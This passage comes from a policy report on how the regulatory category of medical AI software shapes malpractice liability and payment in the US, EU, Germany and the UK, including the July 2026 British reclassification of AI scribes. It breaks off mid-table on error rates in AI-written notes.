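This helps less with a missed diagnosis. The woman with the clot had no treatment to refuse, and she may not have known that her doctor was using software. She would probably have to show that a better warning would have led the doctor to order another test. The doctrine also fits poorly with Version C, which has no doctor between the software and the patient, so its maker would have a much weaker argument that it had warned the right person.

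Congress excluded decision support such as Version B from device law partly because a doctor is supposed to be able to check its recommendations, so the software does not need FDA review beforehand. If the software later misses a diagnosis, the maker can use the same ability to check to argue that the doctor is to blame, presenting the disclosures that make checking possible as its warning to the doctor.

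Holding the doctor liable would be fair if doctors could check for everything the software's list leaves out, but a doctor who investigated every possible omission would lose most of the time the software was supposed to save. Still, the maker can reasonably argue that a competent doctor should consider a lung clot in a breathless patient with chest pain, whatever the software lists.

### What mock jurors think

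Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI can make a doctor's legal position worse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how a team led by the university's Grayson Baird asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist sued by a patient or family for missing either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case. One did not mention AI, while the others varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rates.

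*If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which participants judged a radiologist more harshly when AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect. A hospital's lawyer would therefore want those error rates in evidence, but they may be hard to find if the product's maker published little about its testing.

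A second experiment kept the AI's finding the same and changed how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about a brain scan that AI had flagged as abnormal and a radiologist had judged clear. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist looked at the scan before and after seeing the result. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who looked twice.

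The difference of about 22 percentage points gives hospitals a reason to have radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's output. Reading each scan twice takes longer, though, and more than half of the participants sided against the radiologist even when the radiologist had done so.

The Brown experiment varied the AI's output and the information about its errors, but neither it nor the Penn State experiment varied the AI's regulatory category. The results therefore don't show whether jurors would forgive a doctor more readily for trusting an FDA-cleared product than an unreviewed one. Participants also judged short written cases on their own, without the expert witnesses and group discussion of a real trial. In both experiments, they judged the doctor most harshly when the AI was right and the doctor was wrong. The woman's doctor is in a different position because Version B also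 missed the clot.

### Healthcare providers ask FDA to hold developers accountable

In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers responded to an FDA discussion paper by asking the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The paper drew more than 500 comments. The groups argued that the companies that make these tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

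There is a good argument for holding the maker liable for faults that only the maker can see. The maker knows what data it used and can test the model on thousands of cases, while a doctor sees one answer at a time. The argument is weaker where the doctor has information that the software lacks, such as how ill the patient looks.

The industry's comments put more weight on the doctor's role. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) drew on feedback from device makers, AI model providers and healthcare systems. The Chamber wants the rules to center on patient safety, "clinician oversight, and operational feasibility", and warns that badly calibrated regulation could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful tools. Its letter came out three days before Vaidya's article, so it is not a direct reply to the providers.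 If the rules treat clinician oversight as a main safeguard, a company can more easily argue that the clinician should have caught the error.

The FDA can give the providers only part of what they want. It can require developers to test their devices, disclose more and monitor performance after sale, but state law and the courts determine who pays for malpractice.

Stricter FDA rules could give patients more reason to sue doctors. If the agency wrote detailed special controls for generative AI devices, makers that complied could cite *Dickson* and *Higginbottom* to argue that federal law preempts patients' claims against them. Providers who want developers to share the liability, as well as do more testing, would also need Congress or the courts to limit preemption.

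### How the EU's new liability law uses the category

The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly does what the American providers want. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 law continues to cover products already on sale. Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug Device Developments of 2025* (2025) predicts that the directive will generally make claims against manufacturers easier, and that it will expose software companies to new liability because its definition of a product includes software.

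Under the directive, an injured patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. An EU court does not have to decide whether Version B is a product or a service, even if the company supplies it over the internet. A doctor's contribution to the injury does not reduce the company's liability, although the company may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor under national law. The woman with the clot could therefore claim her full loss from the company if she can prove the software was defective.

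The category matters most when a patient has to prove that a product is defective, because it determines which safety requirements are mandatory. A court must presume a defect if the patient shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. The patient can rely on a breach of the MDR only if the software is a medical device, of any class. For AI devices in class IIa or above, she may eventually be able to rely on breaches of the AI Act's high-risk rules too.

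Version B is at least class IIa in the EU. The woman could look for gaps in its clinical evaluation, such as a failure to test it on patients with chest pain. Once the high-risk rules apply, she could also ask whether the training data adequately represented women of her age. If lawmakers instead move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act, she could not rely directly on a breach of those data rules.

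A maker that puts its product in the wrong category risks facing the presumption of defect. Suppose a company sells an ambient scribe as a paperwork aid but also advertises better diagnoses, and a court decides that the scribe was a medical device all along. The company may then have failed to meet most of the MDR's requirements, and an injured patient could use any breach related to the injury to obtain the presumption.

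The directive contains other presumptions that apply to any product, so they could help a patient who is suing over a large language model whether or not it is a device. A court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered. It can also do so if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that one is likely.

Stricter regulation affects makers' liability in opposite ways in the United States and the EU. In the United States, a high category may give a maker some legal security, because the most demanding FDA review offers the best protection from lawsuits. In the EU, a notified body's certificate does not block a patient's claim, and a higher class gives the patient more rules to check for breaches. A European maker gains legal security mainly by complying with the rules of whatever category its product is in.

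The directive covers manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain, but not a doctor's mistakes. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have included claims against hospitals that used AI carelessly. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. National law therefore still governs claims against European doctors and hospitals, so the same missed clot could lead to different results in France and Poland.

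## How the category affects who pays

FDA clearance lets a company sell its software but doesn't require any insurer to pay for it. Usually a hospital or clinic buys the software and then, if it can, bills an insurer for using it. In the United States, a product's category affects which payment routes it can use but has little effect on how much is paid. In Germany, the device class helps determine whether public insurers pay for a health app.

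### Four steps to a Medicare payment

Medicare pays for the use of a new product only if the product gets through four steps:

1. It must fit a benefit category, one of the kinds of care that Congress allows Medicare to pay for, such as hospital stays, doctors' services and diagnostic tests. Software is not on the list, so it has to count as part of something that is.
2. Its use must be "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness. CMS can decide this for the whole country, but it leaves most decisions to the regional contractors that process claims.
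3. The hospital or doctor needs a billing code that describes the service. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the main set of codes.
4. CMS or a contractor sets a rate. There may be no separate rate if Medicare treats the software as part of a service it already pays for.

FDA status matters mainly in steps 2 and 3. Medicare generally does not cover a device without the FDA authorisation it needs, except in approved clinical studies. The AMA gives a service a permanent code only if the devices involved have any authorisation the law requires, but this condition does not apply to the temporary codes it issues for newer services. Software outside device law needs no authorisation, so in principle it could meet both conditions. But much of it helps with work that Medicare already pays a doctor to do, so there is nothing extra to bill.

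Some payments depend on the exact device type. Since 2025, Medicare has paid clinicians for supplying digital mental health treatment, but only if FDA has authorised the software as a computerised behavioural therapy device. CMS later extended these payments to a similar device type for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A meditation app sold as a general wellness product doesn't qualify, even if it teaches some of the same exercises.

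### Viz.ai and the add-on payment

Medicare pays a hospital a single sum for an inpatient stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and how ill the patient is, as the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* explains. A hospital that uses new software during the stay normally gets nothing extra. The new technology add-on payment is an exception that covers part of the cost, usually for two or three years, until the standard rates account for it.

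This payment requires FDA authorisation. A company must also show that the technology is new, that the standard payment is too low to cover it, and that it is a substantial clinical improvement over existing care. Software sold under FDA enforcement discretion has no authorisation, so it can't qualify.

In 2020, Viz.ai's stroke program ContaCT became the first AI software to receive an add-on payment. FDA had accepted evidence that the program was accurate, but CMS asked whether it made patients better off. CMS accepted the company's argument that alerting a specialist sooner led to faster treatment.

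The maximum was $1,040 per patient, which was 65% of an estimated cost of $1,600. A hospital received the full amount only if the stay cost at least $1,600 more than the standard payment. For example, if a stay cost $800 more, Medicare added 65% of the $800, or $520. If the stay cost less than the standard payment, Medicare added nothing.

Hospitals bought ContaCT by subscription, which made the cost per patient hard to estimate because it depended on how many patients shared the subscription. A busy stroke centre could collect more for each patient than it had spent. The payment has since ended, so the $1,040 figure no longer applies.

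CMS still grants add-on payments for AI. *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that Aidoc announced one in August 2026 for software that checks body CT scans for a broad set of urgent findings. Aidoc built the software on a foundation model, but it qualified as an FDA-cleared device with a defined use.

Until now, devices with FDA's Breakthrough designation, which is for promising treatments or tests for serious conditions, have had an easier route. CMS accepted the designation in place of proof of newness and clinical improvement, so the company had to show only that the device was costly. HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) reports that CMS is abolishing this route, and IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* gives the effective date as 1 October 2027. In July, CMS also proposed ending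 the equivalent route for temporary device payments in outpatient care (Holland & Knight (2026)).

Payment will therefore depend less on an FDA designation and more on evidence about patient outcomes. This seems reasonable, since FDA grants the designation based on what a device might do, often before the company has finished testing it. But few AI companies have such evidence, and small ones may struggle to pay for a study before they have any income from Medicare.

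### A billing code for diabetic eye screening

IDx-DR, the retinal software that FDA authorised in 2018, got through Medicare's steps more easily than most AI. Medicare already covers a yearly eye exam for people with diabetes, so the benefit category was clear. The software also produces a result without a specialist, so a clinic could bill for it as a separate service. The AMA's code for retinal imaging with an automatic analysis and report, 92229, took effect in January 2021.

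At first, Medicare's regional contractors set the price of this exam in doctors' offices. Medicare introduced a national rate in 2022 and has since paid roughly $40 to $50 per exam. Any company with suitable authorised software can use the code, so IDx-DR's maker gave its competitors a route to payment as well as a route through FDA.

HeartFlow's software, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, also came through De Novo and is in class II. Medicare pays hospital outpatient departments about $1,000 for the analysis. One product's payment is more than 20 times the other's, even though both had the same kind of FDA decision and are in the same class. Medicare's rates depend on what it estimates a service costs to provide, which FDA's risk class doesn't measure.

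Even when AI software has a billing code, doctors may not use it much. In a 2023 study in *NEJM AI*, Kevin Wu and colleagues searched about 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for AI billing codes. Only two uses had more than 10,000 claims: heart artery analysis, with about 67,000, and diabetic eye screening, with about 15,000. Use was more common in richer, urban areas with academic hospitals.

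At $50 each, 15,000 eye exams would bring clinics $750,000, and the makers would get only part of it. Private insurers paid more, with a median negotiated price of about $128. The database doesn't cover every American patient, and billing has had more than three years to grow since, so the real market is larger. The figures are also of little help in measuring the use of AI that hospitals don't bill for, which includes most software that reads scans.

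An older example suggests some caution about paying for each use. In the early 2000s, Medicare began paying extra when radiologists used software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms, and most American clinics adopted it. The software was then in class III and had premarket approval, which requires the FDA's most demanding review. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms from about 324,000 women, read with and without the software, and found no improvement in accuracy. Neither the FDA's review nor reliable payment had ensured that the software helped patients.

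### Medicare's 2027 rules for software

The device industry has wanted a clearer system for years. AdvaMed (2026), a trade association for device makers, complained in February that CMS had spent eight years asking for comments on digital medicine but had done little to clarify coverage or payment.

On 2 July, CMS proposed a payment category called "Software as a Medical Service" in *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)*, its annual plan for paying hospital outpatient departments. According to *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* in Becker's, the term means clinical software that uses algorithms to analyse patient data and produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation.

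Medicare normally sets outpatient rates by grouping similar services and averaging what hospitals report spending on them. The method suits an X-ray better than software, because a hospital may pay a flat subscription, or a fee per scan, for a program that resembles nothing else in its group. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare payment, describes CMS's proposed interim solution, which would put 36 billing codes in the new category. CMS would move 21 of them from their current groups into price bands for new technology, at close to their 2026 rates. The blog calls this a "holding pen" because CMS had not yet chosen a permanent way to value software.

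CMS also proposed moving payment for software that reanalyses existing laboratory results from the laboratory fee schedule to the payment systems for doctors and hospital outpatients, according to McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways* and the College of American Pathologists' *CMS proposes new payment framework for diagnostic software* (2026). Patients could pay more as a result, because Medicare normally charges them nothing for a laboratory test but 20% of the price of a doctor's or outpatient service.

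CMS issued the final outpatient rule on 3 November (Muoio, 2026, *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*) and announced the final rule for doctors the next day. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, reports that Medicare recognised software as a medical service in a payment rule that month. AdvaMed's complaint is therefore partly out of date. But CMS is still asking industry how to value some AI services, and AI still has no single payment route.

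According to Bettelheim, device and technology companies have pressed CMS for a dedicated payment system for algorithm-based services that FDA has approved. This would give CMS an easy way to exclude untested software, but it would also favour companies that have already paid for FDA review, which for many AI devices involved no prospective study.

CMS will also have to decide what to do when AI replaces some of a doctor's work. Medicare's rates for doctors depend heavily on the time and effort a service takes. Bettelheim points out that Medicare could end up paying for labour that the service no longer needs.

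### Software that hospitals pay for themselves

Ambient scribes have no such payment route. Hospitals pay for them out of their general budgets, as they do for e-mail, usually by subscription. They hope to recover the money by saving doctors' time, retaining staff, or seeing more patients. Software outside device law can therefore succeed commercially without an insurer deciding whether it works.

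An AI scribe can also raise what a hospital earns from insurers. Doctors bill for a visit partly according to its complexity, and more complete notes can support a more expensive code. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, warned in September that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing and push up costs in the short term, though he still expects long-term savings (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). If more complete notes do raise bills, insurers will in effect be paying for scribes without having assessed them.

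The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank that Bettelheim cites, found that limited payment for clinical AI has led health systems to prioritize administrative AI, which brings more reliable financial benefits. Administrative AI may therefore attract the most money while receiving the least scrutiny.

Device status is worth its cost to a maker only if it leads to payments or sales the maker couldn't otherwise get. FDA's standard fee in the year to September 2026 was $26,067 for a 510(k) submission, $173,782 for a De Novo request and $579,272 for premarket approval, with discounts for small companies. The De Novo fee equals Medicare's payment for about 3,900 eye exams at $45 each. Clinical studies and a quality system usually cost much more than the fee.

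Diagnostic software that replaces a specialist's reading can justify the expense of device status because clinics can bill for what it does. Its developers also have little choice, since software that analyses images can't avoid device law. For Version A of the imaginary application, the consultation summariser, device status would be a waste of money because hospitals will buy the summariser without it and Medicare doesn't pay separately for writing notes.

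Version B, which lists possible diagnoses for a doctor, is a less clear case. Medicare already pays the doctor to make a diagnosis, so FDA clearance would probably not earn a separate payment. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to meet the four criteria and stay outside device law. That could change if CMS began paying well for FDA-authorised software that produces diagnoses. Some companies might then add image analysis or make bolder claims so that their software counts as a device.

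Version C, which advises patients at home, must be regulated as a device, and its main difficulty is fitting a Medicare benefit category. Medicare has no general benefit for apps that patients use by themselves, so the company could get FDA authorisation and still have no one to bill for the product.

### ACCESS and TEMPO

CMS has acknowledged that ordinary Medicare lacks an adequate way to pay for new kinds of technology-supported care, according to Orrick's *CMS and FDA Announce Initiatives to Expand Access to Digital Health Technologies* (2025). The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) adds that payment for such products has often been hard to obtain even after FDA authorised them.

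CMS responded with ACCESS, a voluntary ten-year payment experiment. Participating organisations receive recurring payments for managing patients with chronic conditions and must show that the patients improve (Reed Smith). The original conditions include high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic musculoskeletal pain and depression. CMS set the payments at roughly $180 to $420 for a patient's first year, depending on the condition. It also plans to publish each participant's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were.

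Software used in ACCESS does not need its own billing code. An organisation could spend its ACCESS payments on an app, a nurse or both, as long as its patients' health improves enough. A product's category therefore matters less than elsewhere in Medicare, although Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* notes that FDA generally expects any device used in the programme to be authorised.

FDA's linked pilot, TEMPO, allows exceptions to that expectation. A manufacturer whose device has no authorisation can ask FDA for enforcement discretion while ACCESS participants use it. FDA may then choose not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation and the rules on investigational devices, informed consent and ethics review (Alston & Bird, 2026). In return, the manufacturer collects data on how the device performs. FDA began accepting statements of interest in January 2026. It expected to choose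 about ten American manufacturers for each clinical area and to reject devices that could pose a serious risk (ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO*).

TEMPO reverses the usual order, in which a company first pays for evidence, then obtains authorisation and finally looks for an insurer. Small companies often can't afford to wait that long. Under TEMPO, a participant in ACCESS can earn Medicare payments while using the device, and the manufacturer can use the resulting data to apply for full authorisation.

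Under this arrangement, patients will use devices that FDA has not reviewed, possibly without the protections of a clinical trial. Excluding devices with serious risks reduces the danger, but ArentFox Schiff points out that FDA had not defined the threshold or specified how much evidence a company needs beforehand. Paying for results should expose an app that fails to lower blood pressure, but not necessarily one that helps most patients and occasionally gives dangerous advice.

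ACCESS started in July 2026, and in 2027 CMS will add chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorder and help quitting tobacco (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). Landi (2026), in *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*, calls the expansion rapid and reports that officials want other insurers to adopt similar arrangements.

In November CMS published an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI that would take the approach further. Bettelheim reports that CMS proposes payment by results for AI used in chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, and that the administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care. CMS would start with lower-risk uses and allow AI more autonomy as evidence accumulates. It wants AI to be "better than today" and argues that the risks of AI should be weighed against the delays and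 errors of existing care. This comparison is sensible, but it requires good data on how often existing care goes wrong, and such data are hard to get for errors like missed diagnoses.

### Germany's prescribable apps

Germany links payment directly to device class. Since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe certain health apps, known as DiGA, and the public insurers that cover about nine in ten Germans must pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps to add to the official list.

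| Category under EU device law | Can the app join? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | No | None accepted |
| Class I or IIa | Yes | A medical benefit, or an improvement in how patients receive or manage care; the maker may join provisionally while it gathers the evidence |
| Class IIb | Yes, since 2024 | A medical benefit, shown in a prospective comparative study before joining |
| Class III | No | None accepted |

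A product must therefore be classed as a device before it can be paid for, as with Medicare's add-on. Among devices, a higher class makes payment harder to get. A class IIa app can earn money for a year or more before its maker has proved that it works. A class IIb app needs that proof before it can join the scheme, and a class III app can't join however good its evidence is.

Requiring better evidence for apps that could do more harm makes some sense, but it also gives companies another reason to word their claims modestly. A maker whose app is on the border between class IIa and IIb could gain a year's income by saying it "informs" treatment instead of "driving" it.

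The app must also be mainly for patients, which rules out Version B even though it is a device in the EU. Version C is in class IIb, so it would need a comparative study. It would also fit the system badly, because patients normally need a prescription or an existing diagnosis to get a DiGA, but people use Version C to find out whether they need a doctor. A version that also named the disease would probably be ineligible, as a class III device.

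The Commission's proposed Rule 11 could change which apps qualify and how many checks they face. If the migraine app dropped to class I, it could still join the German list, but BfArM would be the only outside body to examine it before insurers started paying.

German insurers object most strongly to the price. A maker sets its own price for the first year, then negotiates with the insurers' national association. The association reports that makers initially asked for an average of more than €500 for a prescription, which typically lasts three months, while negotiated prices averaged a little over €200. Patients had activated about 860,000 apps by the end of 2024, at a cost of €234 million. Only about one in five of the listed apps had a proven benefit when they were first listed.

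Insurers can fairly complain that they pay the highest price when the evidence is weakest. For makers, the later price cut can be severe. An arbitration board cut the price of the obesity app Zanadio from about €500 to €218, and its maker filed for insolvency in 2023. A law passed in 2024 now requires at least 20% of a negotiated price to depend on results, which brings Germany a little closer to the approach CMS is testing in ACCESS.

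## The British dispute over AI note-taking software

In July 2026, British authorities stopped treating most ambient scribes as medical devices because they no longer considered summarising a consultation a medical purpose. Neither the software nor the law had changed, and some doctors objected to the decision.

### NHS England's position in 2025

*New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, an analysis by the law firm Bristows, traces the uncertainty to February 2025, when MHRA published ambiguous guidance on digital mental health products. On 27 April, NHS England, which runs England's National Health Service (NHS), issued its own guidance for organisations that wanted to use scribes. In *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, the lawyer Sinclair McAusland read the NHS guidance as following MHRA's position at the time, that a scribe was a device if it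 produced summaries for a medical purpose.

The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says that a product that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, because a qualified user can easily check the text. It classes the use of generative AI to summarise the transcript as "high functionality", which probably makes the product a device. This is a sensible guide to risk, since a summary leaves things out by design. But the legal definition depends on what the maker intends the product for, not on how sophisticated it is.

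In June 2025, NHS England warned hospitals and family doctors about AI note-taking software that did not meet its standards. Its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, told them to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with the suppliers, according to *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) in HSJ, a trade journal for health managers. Tech Monitor reported that several non-compliant products were in widespread use at the time. NHS England added that the local hospital trust, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable for using one.

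SSLMCs, a group of local committees representing family doctors, told practices that any scribe summarising consultations now needed at least class I status. Scribes that generated diagnoses or management plans needed class IIa status (HSJ, 2026).

NHS England then set up a registry of suppliers to help hospitals choose, in what one national official had called a "Wild West" market. It opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) promised savings of up to two or three minutes per consultation. According to the application notice, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), suppliers had to show:

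- class I registration with MHRA
- a system for monitoring the product after sale
- a completed NHS assessment covering clinical safety, data protection and security
- evidence of benefit in the NHS, such as a case study
- a video of up to three minutes demonstrating each function.

### What class I status had checked

These requirements were less strict than they look. No approved body reviews a class I manufacturer's declaration that its product complies with the law. The registry added little scrutiny, because suppliers could "self-declare compliance" and NHS staff checked mainly that each application was complete. Suppliers had to describe their model's accuracy, but neither the declaration nor the registry required an independent party to measure how often the notes were wrong.

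Many companies also rushed to register. The consultancy 8fold Governance writes that this led numerous NHS leaders to question the quality of the companies' controls, and some people to call for an end to self-certification.

Class I status still had some value after a product went on sale, because the maker had to monitor it for problems and report serious incidents to the MHRA, which could take action against makers that did not. A hospital would have been wrong, however, to take registration as proof that the software's notes were accurate.

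### The July 2026 guidance

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published its guidance on AI scribes, a month after HSJ reported that the change was coming. The guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), gives nine examples, five of which fall outside medical device law. In those five, the scribe transcribes a consultation, summarises it, organises the information into lists, suggests clinical codes or drafts a letter, and in each case a clinician reviews the result. The FDA has taken a similar view of documentation software.

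The other four examples are devices, and most of them closely resemble one of the first five.

| Outside device law | Medical device | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation | The same software, advertised as guiding diagnosis and treatment | A marketing claim |
| Summarises a consultation | Also offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | An extra feature |
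| Drafts a letter from the conversation and the patient's record | Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | New clinical information |
| Transcribes a consultation | Also saves the transcript, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them | No clinician reviews it |

The first pair (Examples 2 and 7) is the oddest, because the scribe with the bolder advertising makes no more mistakes than the other one. There is still a case for treating it differently, since doctors who hear that a product guides diagnosis may rely on it more, and a company that promises better outcomes should have to prove them. But treating it differently does not address the mistakes made by the scribe with modest advertising.

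The second pair (Examples 2 and 6) shows that labels and disclaimers may not keep a product from being treated as a device. The maker of the "insights" scribe labels it as an administrative aid that gives no clinical suggestions, and includes a warning that insights are "not intended to replace traditional methods of diagnosis or treatment". MHRA still treats the product as a device because the maker built the feature, put it in the interface and discussed it in sales material.

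In MHRA's example on clinical codes, which are standard labels for conditions and treatments, the software may suggest the code for asthma if someone in the room says "asthma". The example does not cover software that infers asthma from a description of wheezing at night. A language model can easily do both, so the maker has to restrict it to the first.

If a summarising scribe invents a diagnosis, MHRA does not consider the error alone enough to give the product a medical purpose. It expects makers to reduce the risk through design before they resort to warnings. Bristows points out that MHRA has no jurisdiction over software that isn't a device, so it is unclear how the regulator could enforce this expectation. MHRA might treat a failure to restrict the software as an implied medical claim, which would make the product a device.

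Bristows also finds it unclear from MHRA's Example 8 whether saving a transcript without a clinician's review would be enough to make a scribe a device, because the scribe in that example also orders tests. Bristows thinks it probably would be enough, since software that writes unchecked entries in a patient's record does more than help a clinician with paperwork.

### British class rules and "direct diagnosis"

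A scribe that qualifies as a device also needs a class. Great Britain uses the classification rules of an EU directive that the EU has since replaced with the MDR. The directive has no rule specifically for software, so MHRA applies its rules for "active" devices, broadly those that run on power. Two of these rules matter most for scribes.

Rule 10 puts a device intended for diagnosis in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis" or monitors vital physiological processes, and in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Rule 12 puts all other active devices in class I.

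MHRA considers that a product allows direct diagnosis if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It provides the diagnosis by itself.
- It provides decisive information for making a diagnosis.
- Its maker claims that it can perform a clinician's diagnostic tasks or support the clinician in performing them.

If lay people use the product, an indicative diagnosis may be enough. The MHRA interprets "decisive information" broadly. A scribe that uses a consultation to estimate the probability of a disease may be in class IIa if its maker intends doctors to rely on that estimate when choosing treatment.

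The MHRA does not assign classes to its nine examples, but the third condition seems to fit the scribe that its maker advertises as guiding diagnosis. If so, a single advertising claim moves the software from outside device law to class IIa, skipping class I. An approved body would then have to certify it.

Version A of the imaginary application matches MHRA's example of a summarising scribe and is not a device. Version B lists possible diagnoses for a doctor, so it is probably a device, and probably in class IIa because it supports diagnostic work. MHRA's closest example, the "insights" scribe, is a device whether or not its output includes an explanation. The company would therefore have a weak objection if it argued that Version B cites sources while MHRA's example shows doctors little or none of its reasoning.

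Version C, which tells patients whether to go to hospital, is in class IIa if its advice counts as an indicative diagnosis. Otherwise, the company could argue for class I and avoid outside review. In the EU, Version C is in class IIb, and class IIb is the cautious choice for Version B, so British law is less strict for both.

The MHRA guidance does not cover Northern Ireland, where the MDR applies. Bristows notes that the EU has no definitive guidance on scribes, despite long-standing rumours that a committee is considering a case referred by Norway's regulator.

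### What scribes lost and what the NHS still requires

The MHRA's *Register medical devices to place on the market* sets out a duty to register with the regulator, but this does not apply to the maker of an AI scribe that is not classed as a medical device. Nor does device law require that maker to monitor the product after sale, send the MHRA trend reports, or report serious incidents, which include events that might have led to death or a serious decline in health even if nobody was harmed.

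NHS rules still apply. Bird & Bird's *Ambient Scribing in the NHS* (2026), another law firm's analysis, concludes that there is "no compliance-free pathway". The supplier must assess its product's clinical safety under an NHS standard called DCB0129. The hospital or practice must do its own assessment, with a hazard log and a monitoring plan, under a companion standard, DCB0160. Both the supplier and the hospital or practice must also comply with data protection law.

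In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA told hospital boards that clinicians remain responsible for checking AI-written notes before relying on them. They said boards should also train staff, watch for new functions that might make a scribe a medical device, and secure the right to audit suppliers, including when a supplier updates its AI model. Auditing at that point is useful because an update can suddenly change a scribe's error rate.

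These duties work only if they are enforced. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, examined electronic prescribing systems in May 2026. Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026) reports that HSSIB found national bodies did not adequately oversee compliance with digital clinical safety standards. Oversight of scribes now depends mainly on standards of this kind.

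NHS England reissued the registry's application notice on the same day that the guidance changed. The new notice no longer lists class I registration among the things suppliers must demonstrate, but a sentence near the top still requires them to hold it. The law firm Bird & Bird still advises that suppliers will generally need to register as device makers. The joint letter asks for device certification only "where applicable", which suggests that the leftover sentence is a mistake.

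By 8 October the registry had 30 suppliers. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* (2026) states that local NHS organisations are responsible for all assurance and decision-making. A small practice therefore has to judge a scribe's safety with far fewer experts than NHS England has.

### The Royal College of Physicians' objection

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, argues that scribes both record information and select what is important enough to include in a summary. It calls them "inference machines" whose selections can influence a patient's care. It also objects that similar products could face different rules because they are marketed differently, and that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors.

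The MHRA's examples confirm the point about marketing. The point about responsibility is less clear-cut, because NHS England already expected clinicians to check every note when it treated AI scribes as medical devices. But the college is right that a manufacturer with no duty to report incidents is less accountable.

Anne Kinderlerer, the college's lead on digital health, warns that weak regulation now could lead to failures, a loss of confidence and harsher rules later. She also argues that the decision could leave the NHS with tools that do not work together. The second argument is weaker because class I status never guaranteed that a scribe would connect to a hospital's records, and NHS England tells hospitals to buy scribes that connect, whether or not they are classed as devices.

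According to the college, MHRA holds that a product's status depends on its intended purpose, not on its use of voice technology. MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, defended the guidance, saying it provided the clarity that hospitals, suppliers and clinicians had asked for. Rob Thompson of NHS England made a similar point and promised to introduce scribes "safely, consistently and at scale", according to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies*. Clear rules are useful, but they can still fail to cover a risk.

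The guidance comes closer to an answer by comparing a scribe to software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. The summary may help the experts make decisions, but documenting the meeting is not inherently a medical purpose. This is a fair reading of the legal definition, and probably a better one than NHS England's test of functionality. The college's concern about influence on care is an argument for changing the law.

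techUK, the technology industry's trade association, welcomed the guidance. Its *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) calls device status for scribes "always a cautionary, interim position" and objects to holding a scribe to the same requirements as a diagnostic imaging algorithm. But the requirements differed. NHS England asked only for class I status for summarising scribes, while diagnostic software generally needs assessment by an approved body.

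techUK adds that hospitals may still demand device status when they buy a scribe. That may be difficult in practice, since a maker would have to claim a medical purpose in order to register its product as a device.

### How often AI-written notes are wrong

Studies of errors support the college's view that summarising is more than clerical work. In 2025 Elham Asgari and colleagues, a team linked to the scribe company Tortus, published an analysis of 450 AI-written consultation notes in *npj Digital Medicine*. Clinicians checked all 12,999 sentences in the notes against the transcripts:

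| Error | Number | Rate | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 191 | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 84 |
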